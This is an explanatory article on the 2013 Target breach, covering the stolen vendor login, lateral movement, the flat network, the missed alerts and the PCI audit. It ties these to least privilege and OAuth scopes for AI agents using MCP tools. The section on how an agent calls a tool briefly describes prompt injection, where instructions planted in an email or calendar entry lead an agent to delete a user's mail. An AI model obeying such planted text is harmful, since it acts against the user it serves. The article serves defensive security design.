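# The Target breach and AI agents' tool permissions: vendor credentials, network segmentation and least privilege

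## Accounts, network zones and AI agents' tool permissions

In 2013, intruders used a refrigeration contractor's login to enter the network of Target, an American retailer, then reached its cash registers and stole about 40 million card numbers. Companies now also give logins to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by choosing and calling software tools, often in several outside services at once. Both cases raise the question of how much the holder of one login can reach and what would stop them sooner.

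The contractor had a vendor account, a login that a company gives an outside supplier to use some of the company's systems. An AI agent's login gives a program access in much the same way. Two controls that long predate AI agents limit the harm someone can do with either login. Least privilege restricts what an account may do, and segmentation restricts which machines can connect to which.

### Identity and permission

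Before a shared computer system acts on a request, it has to establish who is asking, usually with a password or some other secret, and determine what that party may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, calls these steps authentication and authorisation. It defines authentication as verifying the identity of a person or other outside agent making a request, and authorisation as granting a "principal" access to certain information. A principal is any party, such as an employee, a supplier or a program, that holds permissions and that an organisation can hold to account.

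In their example, an airline lets a reservation agent book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for the flights in his charge. Both log in with valid credentials, but the airline still has a reason to keep the list from the reservation agent, because police requests for it should go to a manager.

A system can identify its callers well but barely limit what they can do. Kovalenko (2026), in *Securing an MCP Server on ASP.NET Core*, a tutorial for programmers, imagines a company that connects its expenses system to an AI assistant. The system rejects anonymous callers, so a demonstration goes well. Later, a desktop program that should only read receipts approves a payment, and the expenses system accepts a credential issued for a file service. The system verifies each caller's identity but doesn't tie that identity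 to a list of permitted actions.

Two of the eight design principles in the 1975 paper apply directly to such failures. One is least privilege, the rule that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder defended it mainly as a limit on the damage from accidents and errors, so the rule is useful even without an attacker. It also shortens investigations, because there are fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

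The other principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when designers are most likely to make exceptions. To do this, the system needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval, because the permission may have changed since. Least privilege depends on complete mediation, because a narrow permission limits nothing if no software checks it at the moment of use.

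Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. An obvious weakness of least privilege is that someone has to know the job beforehand to decide what access is "necessary to complete the job". An administrator can list the few billing-system pages a supplier needs to send invoices, but a general-purpose assistant may get a different job every hour. Researchers who study agents nonetheless still use the 1975 paper. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took it as one of the fifteen works from which they built *From Agent Traces to Trust*, their survey of how to trace what agents do.

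### Zones, connections and reach

The network's design, not account permissions, determines which machines can exchange traffic. In a flat network, most machines can connect to most others. Segmentation divides the network into zones and allows only listed traffic between them, usually with a firewall, a device or program that checks each attempted connection against a list of rules.

Suppose a shop keeps its office computers in one zone and its cash registers in another. The firewall between them might have a single rule, which lets the server that distributes price changes connect to the registers for that purpose. It drops all other traffic. An office laptop that tries to connect to a register gets no answer, whoever is using it and whatever passwords they know. Refusing by default is another of the 1975 principles. It makes mistakes easier to catch, because an error in the list of permissions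 tends to shut out a legitimate user, who complains. If the firewall instead allowed everything not on a list of prohibitions, an error could let somebody in without anyone noticing.

Least privilege and segmentation are separate controls, and a company can have either without the other. If the shop has its firewall in place but the price server logs in to the registers under an account that can install any software, an intruder who takes over the price server can install software on the registers through the one connection the firewall permits. The firewall treats this as ordinary traffic. On a flat network where every account has narrow permissions, an intruder on an office laptop has no login for the registers, but he can still connect to them, guess passwords and look for a software flaw that lets him in without a password.

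Security engineers use the term "lateral movement" for an intruder's progress from the first system they enter to others in the same organisation or connected to it. Each step normally requires both a way to connect to the next system and a credential that works there. A credential's reach is everything its holder can get to this way, either directly or through other systems and credentials found along the way.

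A repeated step finds every system that a credential holder can reach. S is the set of systems the holder has entered, and K is the set of credentials the holder has. Each round adds to S any system that a system in S can connect to and that accepts a credential in K. Any credentials stored on the new systems then join K. The process stops when a round adds nothing.

For example, a supplier's password may give access to a billing server where a configuration file contains a database administrator's password. If the firewall also lets that server connect to the database, the supplier can reach all the customer records there, even though no one at the company gave it permission to see them. The company can prevent this either by blocking the connection or by replacing the administrator's password in the file with one for an account that can read only billing records. With the second fix, an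 intruder can still reach the database but can read much less of it.

A list of an account's direct permissions therefore understates what the account can do. Saltzer and Schroeder described a version of this problem within a single computer. To answer the question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?", they wrote, one has to check whether O'Hara has access, whether he can change the list of those who have it, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on.

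An attacker can use a software flaw in place of a credential, so even a careful calculation of reach gives only a minimum. The condition about connections is nearly always met for a service that anyone can contact over the public internet, such as a webmail provider. The credential is then the only barrier, unless the service accepts traffic only from certain addresses. AI agents often work through publicly reachable services.

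### How an agent calls a tool

Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining MCP* that a language model on its own produces only text. It cannot open a mailbox or query a database. The application around the model does that, increasingly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data. The AI company Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. Before then, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), every new data source needed its own custom connection. The MCP project compares the standard to a USB-C port, which lets one type of plug fit many devices.

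The Model Context Protocol spread fast, and its main developer kits had close to half a billion downloads a month when the current version was released in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the same announcement, an executive of Honeycomb, a software company, said agents made nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service.

MCP has its own names for the parts. The client belongs to the application that runs the model, and the server is a program that offers tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, sets out the exchange between them. Suppose that a user asks an assistant when the next dentist's appointment is:

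1. The client requests the server's list of tools. For each tool the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs that it takes, and the client passes these to the model.
2. The model proposes a call. It writes out the name of a tool, say one that lists calendar events, and fills in the inputs, such as a range of dates.
3. The client sends the call to the server, along with a stored credential.
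4. The server checks the credential and runs the operation. Often this means a further request to the calendar service itself, under another credential that the server keeps for the purpose.
5. The result goes back to the client, usually as text, and the client adds it to what the model reads. The model then answers the user or proposes another call.

The model need not see a credential, which protects the credential because the model cannot reveal a secret it has never read. But every call that the model can get the software to send runs with the credential's full permissions. In step 5, the result of a call enters the same stream of text as the user's instructions, so an outsider who can write into a calendar entry or an email can try to plant instructions there (prompt injection).

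Several checks can be made along this path, but the Model Context Protocol specification does not require all of them. It requires servers to implement proper access controls, but only recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call. Servers can choose whether to hide tools that a caller has no permission to use. If a server gives the model an identifier for, say, a shopping basket, it should check the caller's authority each time the identifier comes back, rather than treat possession of it as proof. This rule is close to complete mediation. The current version also has no lasting sessions, so each request carries credentials and a server cannot rely on an earlier login.

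AI agent deployments tend to cross company boundaries. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes a typical deployment as a user, a host application, one or more clients and servers, the systems that issue credentials, and behind them, the databases and online services that hold the data. An agent's access can extend through all of these, but one company's firewall covers only that company's part of the route.

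### Tokens, scopes and the gap between instruction and permission

The credential behind a tool is often an OAuth token, a string that lets one application act in another on a user's or company's behalf without a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard's main document, lists the problems that arose when people gave their passwords to other applications. The application had to store the password, often in readable form, and got far more access than it needed, with no time limit. The user could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. A break-in at any one application exposed everything the password protected.

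Hardt illustrates the remedy with a photo-printing service. The user logs in to a system trusted by the photo site and approves the printing service's request. That system then issues the printing service an access token, which it uses to collect the pictures from the photo site without learning the user's password. The token works for a limited time and has a scope, which is the list of actions and data it allows.

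Because access tokens expire, the application may also receive a refresh token, which it can use only to get new access tokens with the same or narrower scope. This spares the user from approving the same request each time an access token expires. The application sends the refresh token only to the system that issues tokens, never to the service that holds the data. Refresh tokens are valuable to attackers because they can outlast many access tokens.

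Scopes differ widely in what they permit. Gmail has one scope for viewing messages and settings, and another for reading, writing, sending and permanently deleting all of a user's email. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that meets their needs, and to request the broadest mail scope only for an application that must delete messages immediately, bypassing the trash. Google Calendar also has one scope for viewing and another that includes editing, sharing and permanent deletion. A developer who needs several Google services can request scopes for all of them together.

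An agent's tool permission is what it is technically able to do, regardless of its instructions. Suppose an agent is instructed only to look up appointments, but its developer connected it with a token left over from an earlier project, whose scope covers the calendar and full control of the mailbox. The instruction influences which calls the model proposes, but the token, together with any checks on the calls, determines which of them succeed. If the model proposes deleting the user's mail, because of a misunderstanding or a planted message, and a tool exists that can send the request, Google's servers receive a valid token with the right scope and delete the mail.

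The proviso about the tool is important because a token can permit more than the software using it does. Cronofy, whose software works with users' calendars, explains to customers why Google's approval screen warns that it will be able to delete calendars permanently. Cronofy needs the full-access scope to create calendars, and that scope also covers deletion, but none of Cronofy's code deletes a calendar. That limit holds only while no other program uses the token, since a thief with a copy could write the missing code in a few lines. Similarly, an agent whose only tool lists events can do nothing else with the token, however broad its scope. But the agent can go beyond listing events if it also has a tool that sends arbitrary requests to the service, or a command line on the machine where the token is stored.

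Agents often have broad tokens. *From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent*, by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, explains that an MCP server may request many permissions because an agent could in theory use any of them, though most users would not want an agent to have so much access. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026) says agents request "the union of everything they might do". Until 2026, Cloudflare users could only approve such a request whole or refuse it, unless the application's developer had built a separate screen for choosing permissions.

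The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent start with few permissions and ask for more. A server can answer a request by naming the scope it requires, such as permission to read files, and the client can then seek approval for that scope. But MCP's authorisation rules advise clients to include the scopes they already hold when they ask for a new one, so that they don't lose permissions other operations need. An agent that follows this advice can end a long task holding every permission it needed along the way.

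## The route from a contractor's login to Target's cash registers

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) gives the fullest public chronology of the Target intrusion. The committee's majority staff compiled it from press reports and outside experts' analyses before Target had finished its own forensic examination. Target's testimony to Congress and the state attorneys general's findings, reported in the Connecticut Attorney General's *Conn. Leads $18.5M Settlement with Target Corporation over 2013 Data Breach* (2017), are stronger evidence. Much of the other evidence comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously, or from security firms that inferred what happened from the malware.

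In the table below, "established" means Target or government investigators have stated the point on the record. "Reported" means journalists got it from unnamed sources, and "inferred" means outsiders deduced it from other evidence.

| Date (2013) | Step | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Late September or earlier | An infected email lets thieves steal the contractor's login | Theft of the login established; email and date reported |
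| 12 November | Intruders first enter Target's network | Established |
| After 12 November | They move from the entry point to internal systems | Established that they did so; method inferred |
| 15–28 November | They try out their malware on a small number of registers | Reported |
| 27 November | Card theft begins | Established |
| 30 November | The malware is on most registers | Reported |
| 2 December | Stolen data start to leave the network | Inferred |
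| 12 December | The Justice Department notifies Target | Established |
| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malware | Established |
| 19 December | Target tells the public | Established |

### The contractor and its login

The contractor was Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration and air-conditioning firm in Sharpsburg, Pennsylvania. Brian Krebs, the independent journalist who broke the news of the breach, identified the firm on 5 February 2014 on his site, KrebsOnSecurity (2014). A week later, sources close to the investigation told KrebsOnSecurity (2014) that the thieves had stolen Fazio's Target login through an email carrying malware, which reached the firm's employees at least two months before the card theft began. Two of the sources said the malware was Citadel, which steals passwords from infected machines, but Krebs could not confirm this.

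Investigators also told Krebs that Fazio took so long to notice because it relied mainly on the free version of Malwarebytes Anti-Malware. That version scanned a machine only on demand, and its licence did not allow business use. Fazio maintained that its security measures complied fully with industry practices.

It isn't clear whether the attackers were after Target from the start. Krebs thought they had probably sent infected emails widely, then looked through their victims for useful ones. The Senate Commerce Committee staff considered whether the attackers had instead started by searching the web for Target's suppliers. Target's public pages would have helped them. Krebs found a page of files for refrigeration contractors that he could open without logging in. Hidden data in one spreadsheet gave an employee's Windows username and the name of part of Target's internal network. Nobody has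 shown that the attackers used any of this.

Fazio said that its data connection with Target was "exclusively for electronic billing, contract submission and project ...", and that it did no remote monitoring or control of Target's heating, cooling or refrigeration. It issued this statement the day after Krebs published his first article on the firm. The popular story that the intruders entered through a connection for monitoring Target's heating and cooling comes from that article, in which Krebs asked why a retailer would give such a firm access to its network. A security expert at a large retailer, describing the industry in general, told KrebsOnSecurity that chains commonly track temperatures and energy use in their stores, and that suppliers log in remotely to maintain the software.

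Fazio had an interest in playing down its access, but a former Target employee gave KrebsOnSecurity a similar account. Nearly all contractors used an external billing system called Ariba and a portal called Partners Online, which handled contracts and projects. Fazio would also have had access to a third system, the Property Development Zone portal.

If that is right, the vendor account was fairly narrow. It let Fazio send bills and handle paperwork, and no source has suggested that it carried any permission over cash registers or customer records. Limiting it to the least privilege the job needed would have removed very few permissions.

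A stronger login might have helped more. Two-factor authentication requires something besides the password, such as a code sent to a phone, so a thief with only the password can't get in. Someone who had managed Target's vendors told KrebsOnSecurity that Target required this only "in rare cases", for suppliers that needed direct access to confidential information. The payment card industry's rules required it for remote access to payment networks, but the billing system was not technically part of one. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thought the omission was defensible if Target believed its network was properly segmented. Target would then have been relying on segmentation to make up for the weak login.

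### Two accounts of the entry point

Target told the Senate in March 2014 that the intruders appeared to have entered on 12 November, and the attorneys general later gave about the same date. Krebs's sources had said 15 November. The 12 November date is better because it was given on the record, and it means the intruders were inside the network for three days before the first reported tests on registers.

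Accounts differ on what Fazio's login opened. In February 2014, Krebs's sources described web portals for billing and projects. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reported that September that Fazio's technicians used the stolen credentials for a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection between a remote computer and a company's internal network. The attorneys general found that the attackers had used a vendor's credentials to access Target's "gateway server". Target described access to "the outermost portion of our network".

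These versions would put the intruders in different positions. Someone who logs in to a web portal can interact with only one application, and needs a flaw or a second credential to take control of the server behind it before trying anything else. Someone who logs in to a VPN can immediately try to connect to other internal machines, as far as the firewall rules allow. Segmentation would then have been the next barrier, and on a flat network there would have been almost no barrier.

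"Gateway server" could describe either arrangement. Krebs's two accounts could also both be true if Fazio's staff used a VPN to reach the portals, though Krebs did not say so.

If the attackers did get in through a portal, it is uncertain which one. The Senate Commerce Committee staff described Ariba as the starting point. But according to an IBM security blog, Ariba appeared to be a cloud service with no direct connection to Target's networks, which would make the other two portals more likely.

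### The missing step

The largest gap in the record is how the intruders got from that entry point to Target's internal systems. The Senate Commerce Committee staff wrote that it was "unclear exactly how" they did so. On the day the staff report came out, Target told the committee that it was still investigating how the intruders had moved through the system "using higher-level credentials". So at some point they held stronger logins than Fazio's, but Target did not say whose these were or where the intruders found them. In 2017, the Connecticut Attorney General announced only that the attackers had used the vendor's credentials "to exploit weaknesses in Target's system".

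A former member of Target's security team, who admitted to speculating, told KrebsOnSecurity that Target's administrators had to maintain the billing system from inside the company. They probably logged in to it with accounts from Active Directory, Microsoft's central directory of a company's Windows machines and accounts. The former employee reasoned that the server must therefore have had some connection to the rest of the corporate network. If so, an intruder who used an invoicing login to take control of the server could have looked there for an administrator's credentials and gained very wide access.

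The most detailed reconstruction came from Aorato, a security startup in Tel Aviv, which announced it in Aorato's *Cybersecurity Firm Reveals Step-by-Step Review of Infamous 2013 Target Attack* (2014). According to SecurityWeek's *Report Examines Unanswered Questions Around Target Attack*, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The intruders used Fazio's login to enter one of Target's web applications for vendors. None of these applications let a user run commands on the server, so the intruders probably exploited a flaw in one of them to upload a program that did.
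2. From that server they looked for machines worth attacking, most likely by querying Active Directory.
3. They stole the password hash of a domain administrator, an account with control over all the Windows machines and accounts in the directory. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that Windows keeps for checking logins. Some Windows logins accept the hash itself as proof of identity, so a thief doesn't need to work out the password.
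4. They used the stolen hash to create a new domain administrator account of their own. This account would keep working even if the owner of the original one changed passwords.
5. With the new account they ran programs on one machine after another, using various tools to get past firewalls, until they reached a customer database and the registers.

Aorato promised in its press release to answer questions that everyone else had left open, but it worked from public reports, so its answers are deductions. Its first recommendation to retailers was to monitor Active Directory, and it sold software for doing that. The reconstruction could still be right, and step 3 fits Target's mention of "higher-level credentials" well.

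The tools that investigators recovered also fit Aorato's account. In *Inside a Targeted Point-of-Sale Data Breach*, Jarvis and Milletary (2014), two researchers at the security firm Dell SecureWorks, examined several files that the Department of Homeland Security had linked to the attack. They found a network scanner, a password cracker, several programs for querying databases, a program for relaying network traffic, and PsExec, which runs programs on remote machines. Most of these would be useful for the steps Aorato described, but also for many other routes. Jarvis and Milletary wrote that the details of the lateral movement were "largely unknown".

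To deposit stolen data on an internal server, the malware logged in as "Best1_user" with a password written into its code. KrebsOnSecurity (2014) traced the name to a BMC Software management product that creates an account called Best1_user for routine tasks. According to BMC's documentation, the account had roughly an administrator's power over its own machine, but nobody could log in with it. Jarvis and Milletary made the same connection and suggested that the attackers had taken over the account to move around the network.

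BMC replied that it had not generated the password and that nothing suggested its products had been compromised. Krebs noted that the attackers could still have used an account that BMC's software had installed.

The BMC theory and Aorato's are compatible, because intruders with a domain administrator's powers could have created an account under a familiar product name or reset the password of an existing one. They did name one of their malicious programs "BladeLogic", after another BMC product. But the code shows the account being used only to collect stolen data, which happened after the intruders had moved from the vendor's entry point to the internal network, so it is weak evidence of how they made that move.

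The two theories point to similar weaknesses. In Aorato's version, a web server for outside suppliers gave intruders a path to a domain administrator's credential. In the BMC version, an unneeded or badly secured default account had far more power than it should have. In both, the excess privilege belonged to Target's internal accounts, and an audit of what Fazio's account could do would not have revealed it.

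### Reading cards from a register's memory

Once on a register, the malware took advantage of the brief moment when the register's software has to handle account data from a card's magnetic stripe in unencrypted form to process the payment. Encrypting the data on disk or on the way to the bank doesn't protect them in that moment.

Jarvis and Milletary analyzed the program and found that it installed itself as a Windows service, a program that starts automatically with the machine, under a name one letter longer than a genuine Windows program's. It looked for the register software by name and read through that software's memory in 10-megabyte blocks, searching for anything formatted like stripe data. It encoded what it found and saved it to a file that looked like an ordinary Windows component.

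Experts disagreed about how advanced the malware was. The Senate Commerce Committee staff quoted a director at the security firm McAfee who called it "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", and a Homeland Security official who called it "incredibly sophisticated". The staff also repeated a report that it was a tailored version of BlackPOS, which sold on criminal forums for about $2,000. Jarvis and Milletary found no credible evidence that BlackPOS's author was involved. They thought it more likely that the attackers had built on the source code of an older memory-reading program.

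Ordinary users can't install a service, so the attackers must have controlled the Administrator account on the registers. No public source explains how they got the program onto so many machines so quickly. Besides PsExec, the recovered files included a Microsoft tool that administrators use to run programs across a network. Jarvis and Milletary took this as a sign that the attackers had distributed their malware much as an IT department distributes an update.

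Unnamed investigators told KrebsOnSecurity that the attackers installed the malware on a small number of registers between 15 November and Thanksgiving (28 November) and checked that it worked. By 30 November, they said, it was on most of Target's registers, during one of the busiest shopping weekends of the year. Target dated the start of the card theft to 27 November, during this trial, so the test registers were probably already collecting customers' card data.

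### Gathering the data and sending them out

The registers could not send their files straight to the attackers, because Target had separated its payment systems from the internet. Jarvis and Milletary describe how the attackers instead relayed the files through machines inside Target. Each infected register connected to a shared folder on an internal server, moved its file there and disconnected. A second server, which could connect to both the first server and the internet, fetched the data about once an hour. It then uploaded the data to outside machines using FTP, an old standard for transferring files without encryption.

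In the sample that the two researchers analysed, the register program waited seven hours between attempts to send data, and sent it only between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. Some versions of the upload program sent data during the same hours, presumably to hide it among other daytime traffic. Harris, Perlroth and colleagues reported in the New York Times (*A Sneaky Path Into Target Customers' Wallets*, 2014) that the registers sent data every hour. Their article may describe a different version of the program or confuse the two stages.

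Target therefore had some segmentation, which forced the attackers to do extra work. It failed because it blocked only the direct connection. A register could still connect to the internal server, and the second server could connect to that one and send files to the internet. Jarvis and Milletary did not know whether the attackers had got around strict limits on outgoing traffic by finding a machine that was allowed to use FTP. The Senate Commerce Committee staff suggested a list of approved outside destinations, which would have blocked uploads to unknown servers even from that machine.

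Jarvis and Milletary identified five versions of the upload program and concluded that the attackers had written most of it during the breach, specifically for Target's network. According to the Senate staff, the attackers installed the first three versions on 30 November and two updates around midnight between 2 and 3 December. Those times seem to come from the Dell SecureWorks analysis, whose timeline shows when the attackers built each program, so they could have installed the versions somewhat later.

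According to Seculert, an Israeli security company that studied the malware, data began to leave Target's network on 2 December. Its chief technology officer told Harris and colleagues that the criminals had waited six days before moving the data out, to avoid setting off alarms. Over the next two weeks they took 11 gigabytes.

Reports differ on where the data went. Seculert described a server in Russia, while Krebs's sources mentioned hacked computers in Miami and Brazil. Jarvis and Milletary found three outside addresses in the malware and believed they belonged to legitimate servers for which the attackers had stolen passwords. The attackers could have collected the files from those servers and moved them on, so the reports don't necessarily conflict.

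### Discovery and the number of records

Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, testified that the company did not know of the breach until the Justice Department contacted it on 12 December. According to Harris and colleagues, investigators had been tracking the criminals overseas and had noticed a pattern of suspicious charges on cards used at Target. JPMorgan Chase warned some card companies of the same pattern, also on 12 December.

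On 11 December, someone began submitting copies of the upload program to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service. Jarvis and Milletary thought Target's staff might have first become suspicious then, one day before the date Mulligan gave.

Gregg Steinhafel, Target's chief executive, heard about the breach on 15 December, the day the company removed most of the malware. The clean-up missed 25 registers that were offline. The Washington Times (2014) reported that the malware on them kept stealing data for another three days, affecting fewer than 150 additional customers. A bank had meanwhile bought a large batch of stolen cards from an online criminal shop and found that all of them had been used at Target. Krebs published the news on 18 December, and Target confirmed it the next morning.

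Target said the intruders stole about 40 million payment cards. The stolen card data included encrypted PINs. On 10 January 2014, Target added that the intruders had also taken up to 70 million records with customers' names, postal and email addresses and phone numbers. The Senate Commerce Committee staff added the two figures to get "as many as 110 million" customers. That is an upper limit, since one customer could appear in both sets. The Connecticut Attorney General later reported that the breach affected more than 41 million card accounts and contact information for more than 60 million customers.

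Senator Patrick Leahy understood Target to have suffered two separate breaches, and asked whether the same malware and people were behind both. Mulligan (2014) replied in *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan* that there was one breach, which affected two types of data. The attorneys general found that the intruders had accessed a customer service database as well as the payment systems. Stronger barriers around the registers alone might therefore have protected the card data but left the contact details exposed.

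### The missed alerts

Target bought a $1.6 million malware detection system from FireEye six months before the breach, according to Forrester's *Target Breach*. A team in Bangalore watched its alerts around the clock and passed anything suspicious to Target's security centre in Minneapolis. In March 2014 Bloomberg Businessweek, which had interviewed more than ten former Target employees and eight people with knowledge of the hack, reported that the system detected the upload program on 30 November, as the attackers installed it. The Bangalore team told the security centre, but no action followed. The system issued more alerts on 2 December. Target's Symantec antivirus software had already detected something malicious on the same server around 28 November.

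FireEye's software could have deleted the malware automatically, but the security team had not allowed it to. The software had also decoded the addresses of the outside servers that would receive the data. But the alert carried only the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate Commerce Committee staff accepted that employees might have taken it for a false alarm if the system often produced them.

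Target gave a milder account in its testimony. It said its security staff had evaluated some of the intruders' activity, and the company was now asking whether different judgements would have led to a different outcome. It added that its security centre opened dozens of cases a day for further assessment. If staff did evaluate the FireEye alerts, they wrongly decided that the alerts could wait, rather than ignoring them.

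In *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2014) argued that the attack had been preventable and that the main problem was that Target had "messed up its incident response". He quoted Businessweek's judgement that the theft would never have happened if the security team had responded when it was supposed to. He also told readers that his new company sold a product for this problem. Several readers replied that a retailer of Target's size must get more false alarms than anyone can investigate. One pointed out that outsiders could hardly judge Target's performance without knowing how many alerts it handled each day.

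The dates support Schneier's argument. The FireEye alert came about two days before the data began to leave, so if staff had disconnected that server at once, they would have cut off the attackers' only known way to get the data out. The argument also doesn't depend on how the intruders got in, whereas anyone claiming that a particular barrier would have stopped them has to guess at the missing step.

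But disconnecting one server would not have removed the intruders. By 30 November they had malware on most of the registers and credentials that let them install it, and they were still revising their upload program. They could have looked for another machine with internet access. To end the threat, Target would have had to trace the alert back to the registers and the stolen accounts, then shut everything down at the same time. When it attempted a full clean-up in December, it missed 25 registers.

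The Senate report uses the "kill chain", a framework that also makes it hard to single out one decisive failure. Researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin introduced it in 2011 as a list of the stages that an attacker has to complete, from choosing a victim and delivering malware to controlling it remotely and taking the data. A defender can stop the attack by blocking any one stage. The Senate Commerce Committee staff counted four main points at which the Target attack might have been stopped: Fazio's weak security, the alerts about malware being installed, the poor isolation of Target's most sensitive systems, and the alerts about the route for taking data out of the network.

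Acting on the alert would have been a less dependable defence than network barriers, because someone had to pick the right case out of dozens on the Saturday after Thanksgiving. A firewall rule needs no such judgement during an attack, although it can't stop an intruder who has an administrator's credentials and a permitted connection. Good barriers would also have worked earlier. The intruders had been inside for eighteen days by the time of the first FireEye alert, and tests that Verizon began for Target that December found nothing to keep someone on the core network away from the registers. The alerts were probably Target's last good chance to prevent the theft, and Target depended on them because so little had stood in the intruders' way before then.

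## How open Target's internal network was

The main evidence that Target had a flat network comes from Verizon, whose security consultants attacked the network at Target's request just after the theft. Target had passed an audit against the card industry's security standard three months earlier, which is hard to reconcile with Verizon's results.

### Verizon's tests

Target hired Verizon within days of the breach because it expected lawsuits from banks seeking to recover the cost of replacing their customers' cards. From 21 December 2013 to 1 March 2014, Verizon's consultants carried out penetration tests, in which specialists attack a company's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained their confidential report and published extracts.

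From Target's core network, the consultants could connect directly to the registers and servers in its stores. They wrote that they had found "no controls limiting their access to any system". In one test, they took over a deli meat scale and used it to connect to checkout registers in a different store. Even a very broad list of permitted connections would probably have excluded this one, because a scale doesn't need to connect to another store's registers.

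The consultants also found many credentials and software flaws that let them take control of machines. Target had a password policy, but its staff weren't following it. Several servers held a file of working network credentials. Some database servers had weak administrator passwords, and some web servers still had the default one. With these, the consultants got into the corporate network and eventually became domain administrators. They also became domain administrators without starting from any password, by exploiting flaws in internal systems and using what they found on each machine to get further.

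Within a week, the consultants cracked 472,308 of Target's 547,470 passwords, or 86%. Cracking means guessing a password, scrambling the guess the way the system does and checking whether the result matches a stored hash. This requires the hashes, and a company's full set is normally kept on its central directory servers, so the consultants probably already had administrator access. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how easily someone could get in. It matters more for getting intruders out, because a thief with that many passwords could keep logging in as ordinary employees after Target closed the account he first stole.

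Verizon had much less success from outside the network. Between 3 and 14 February 2014, its consultants tried to break in from the internet and found flaws in some services, but none that gave them access to the operating system of any machine they tested. Target had previously scanned its systems for flaws but fixed them late or not at all. By the time of the test it was fixing many of the most critical ones within a day or two, so the thieves may have faced weaker outer defences in November. The test result is still consistent with the route they took, because somebody with a stolen vendor login doesn't have to break through those defences.

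### What the tests can support

Krebs called Verizon's findings a "likely playbook" for the attack, but they don't show which of the many open paths the thieves took. The consultants ran these tests from inside the network, with help from Target's red team, the employees whose job is to attack the company's own systems. The thieves started with Fazio's login, and the public record doesn't explain how they got from there to the core network. Verizon's results show that once they reached it, going further would have been easy.

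The tests also came after the theft, starting six days after Target removed most of the malware. By then the company had good reason to close paths to its registers and no obvious reason to open new ones, so if an intruder on the core network could connect to any register on 21 December, he could probably have done so in November too.

These documents are weaker evidence than a published report because they were leaked and Krebs chose the extracts. Target's spokeswoman would neither confirm nor deny that they were authentic. She didn't dispute any finding, but complained about rehashing "a narrative that is nearly two years old".

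"Flat" is a fair description of the inside of the network, although Target did keep the registers from sending data straight to the internet.

### How Target passed its audit

Target told the Senate that the security firm Trustwave had certified it as compliant with the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) on 20 September 2013, less than eight weeks before the intruders entered. The PCI Security Standards Council, which American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa founded in 2006, publishes this set of rules for companies that handle payment cards.

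Version 2.0 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Requirements and Security Assessment Procedures* (2010) applied at the time. Its rules covered the cardholder data environment (the systems that store, process or transmit payment card data) and everything connected to it, so the auditor had to decide which systems were "in scope" before checking any rule.

Segmentation largely determines how much of a company's network a PCI DSS assessment covers. Version 2.0 of the standard did not require companies to separate their card systems from the rest of their networks. The PCI Security Standards Council only "strongly recommended" it, because it could lower the risk and make the audit smaller and cheaper. Without adequate segmentation, the whole network was in scope. The council repeated the point in a 2012 FAQ answer, *What is the scope of a PCI DSS assessment for a network*, which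 counts every system in an unsegmented network as part of the cardholder data environment.

A retailer could therefore comply in two ways. It could build barriers around its card systems and have the auditor examine those systems and the barriers. Or it could leave the network flat and follow every rule across the whole network, so the deli scale would have had to meet the same standard as the register.

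Verizon's findings are awkward for Target whether or not it put its whole network in scope. If it did, Trustwave should have been checking for least privilege throughout, because version 2.0 required companies to limit privileges to what each job needs and to deny access by default. A network that met those requirements should not have had default administrator passwords three months later. If Target had instead claimed that its card systems were separate, Trustwave had to verify that the separation was adequate, yet Verizon later found nothing separating them from the rest of the network.

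Target's statement to the Senate gave the date and result of the audit but not its scope. Target rarely required two-factor logins from vendors, which suggests that the vendors' systems were out of scope, because the practice would be easier to justify if they were.

An honest auditor could miss a failed barrier. Version 2.0 called for a brief explanation of the segmentation and how the auditor had validated it, and the council admitted that the adequacy of any particular design was "highly variable". Auditors could also examine only a sample of stores and machines, and a smaller sample if every store followed the same central procedures, as stores in a big chain tend to. An auditor who checks the registers in a few stores has little reason to try connecting to them from a scale somewhere else. Certification also describes the network on a single date, and one careless change to a firewall's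 rules can break the segmentation afterward.

On 7 November 2013, five days before the intruders entered Target's network, the PCI Security Standards Council announced version 3.0 of PCI DSS in *PCI Council Publishes PCI DSS and PA-DSS Version 3.0* (2013). One new requirement was that companies relying on segmentation run penetration tests to confirm that it worked. But the council treated this as a best practice until 1 July 2015, and companies could keep using version 2.0 until the end of 2014.

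The value of a penetration test depends on the tester's skill. Under Krebs's article on the Verizon report, a reader who said he had been technology chief of a chain with more than 400 stores found it "mind boggling" that Target's own tests had missed all this. Another reader replied that most of the testers they had dealt with ran a scanner, found nothing and stopped, and that senior managers were happy with the result. These accounts are anonymous or unverified, but the council similarly warns in its current guidance that a test that finds nothing is usually a sign of a poor tester rather than a secure network.

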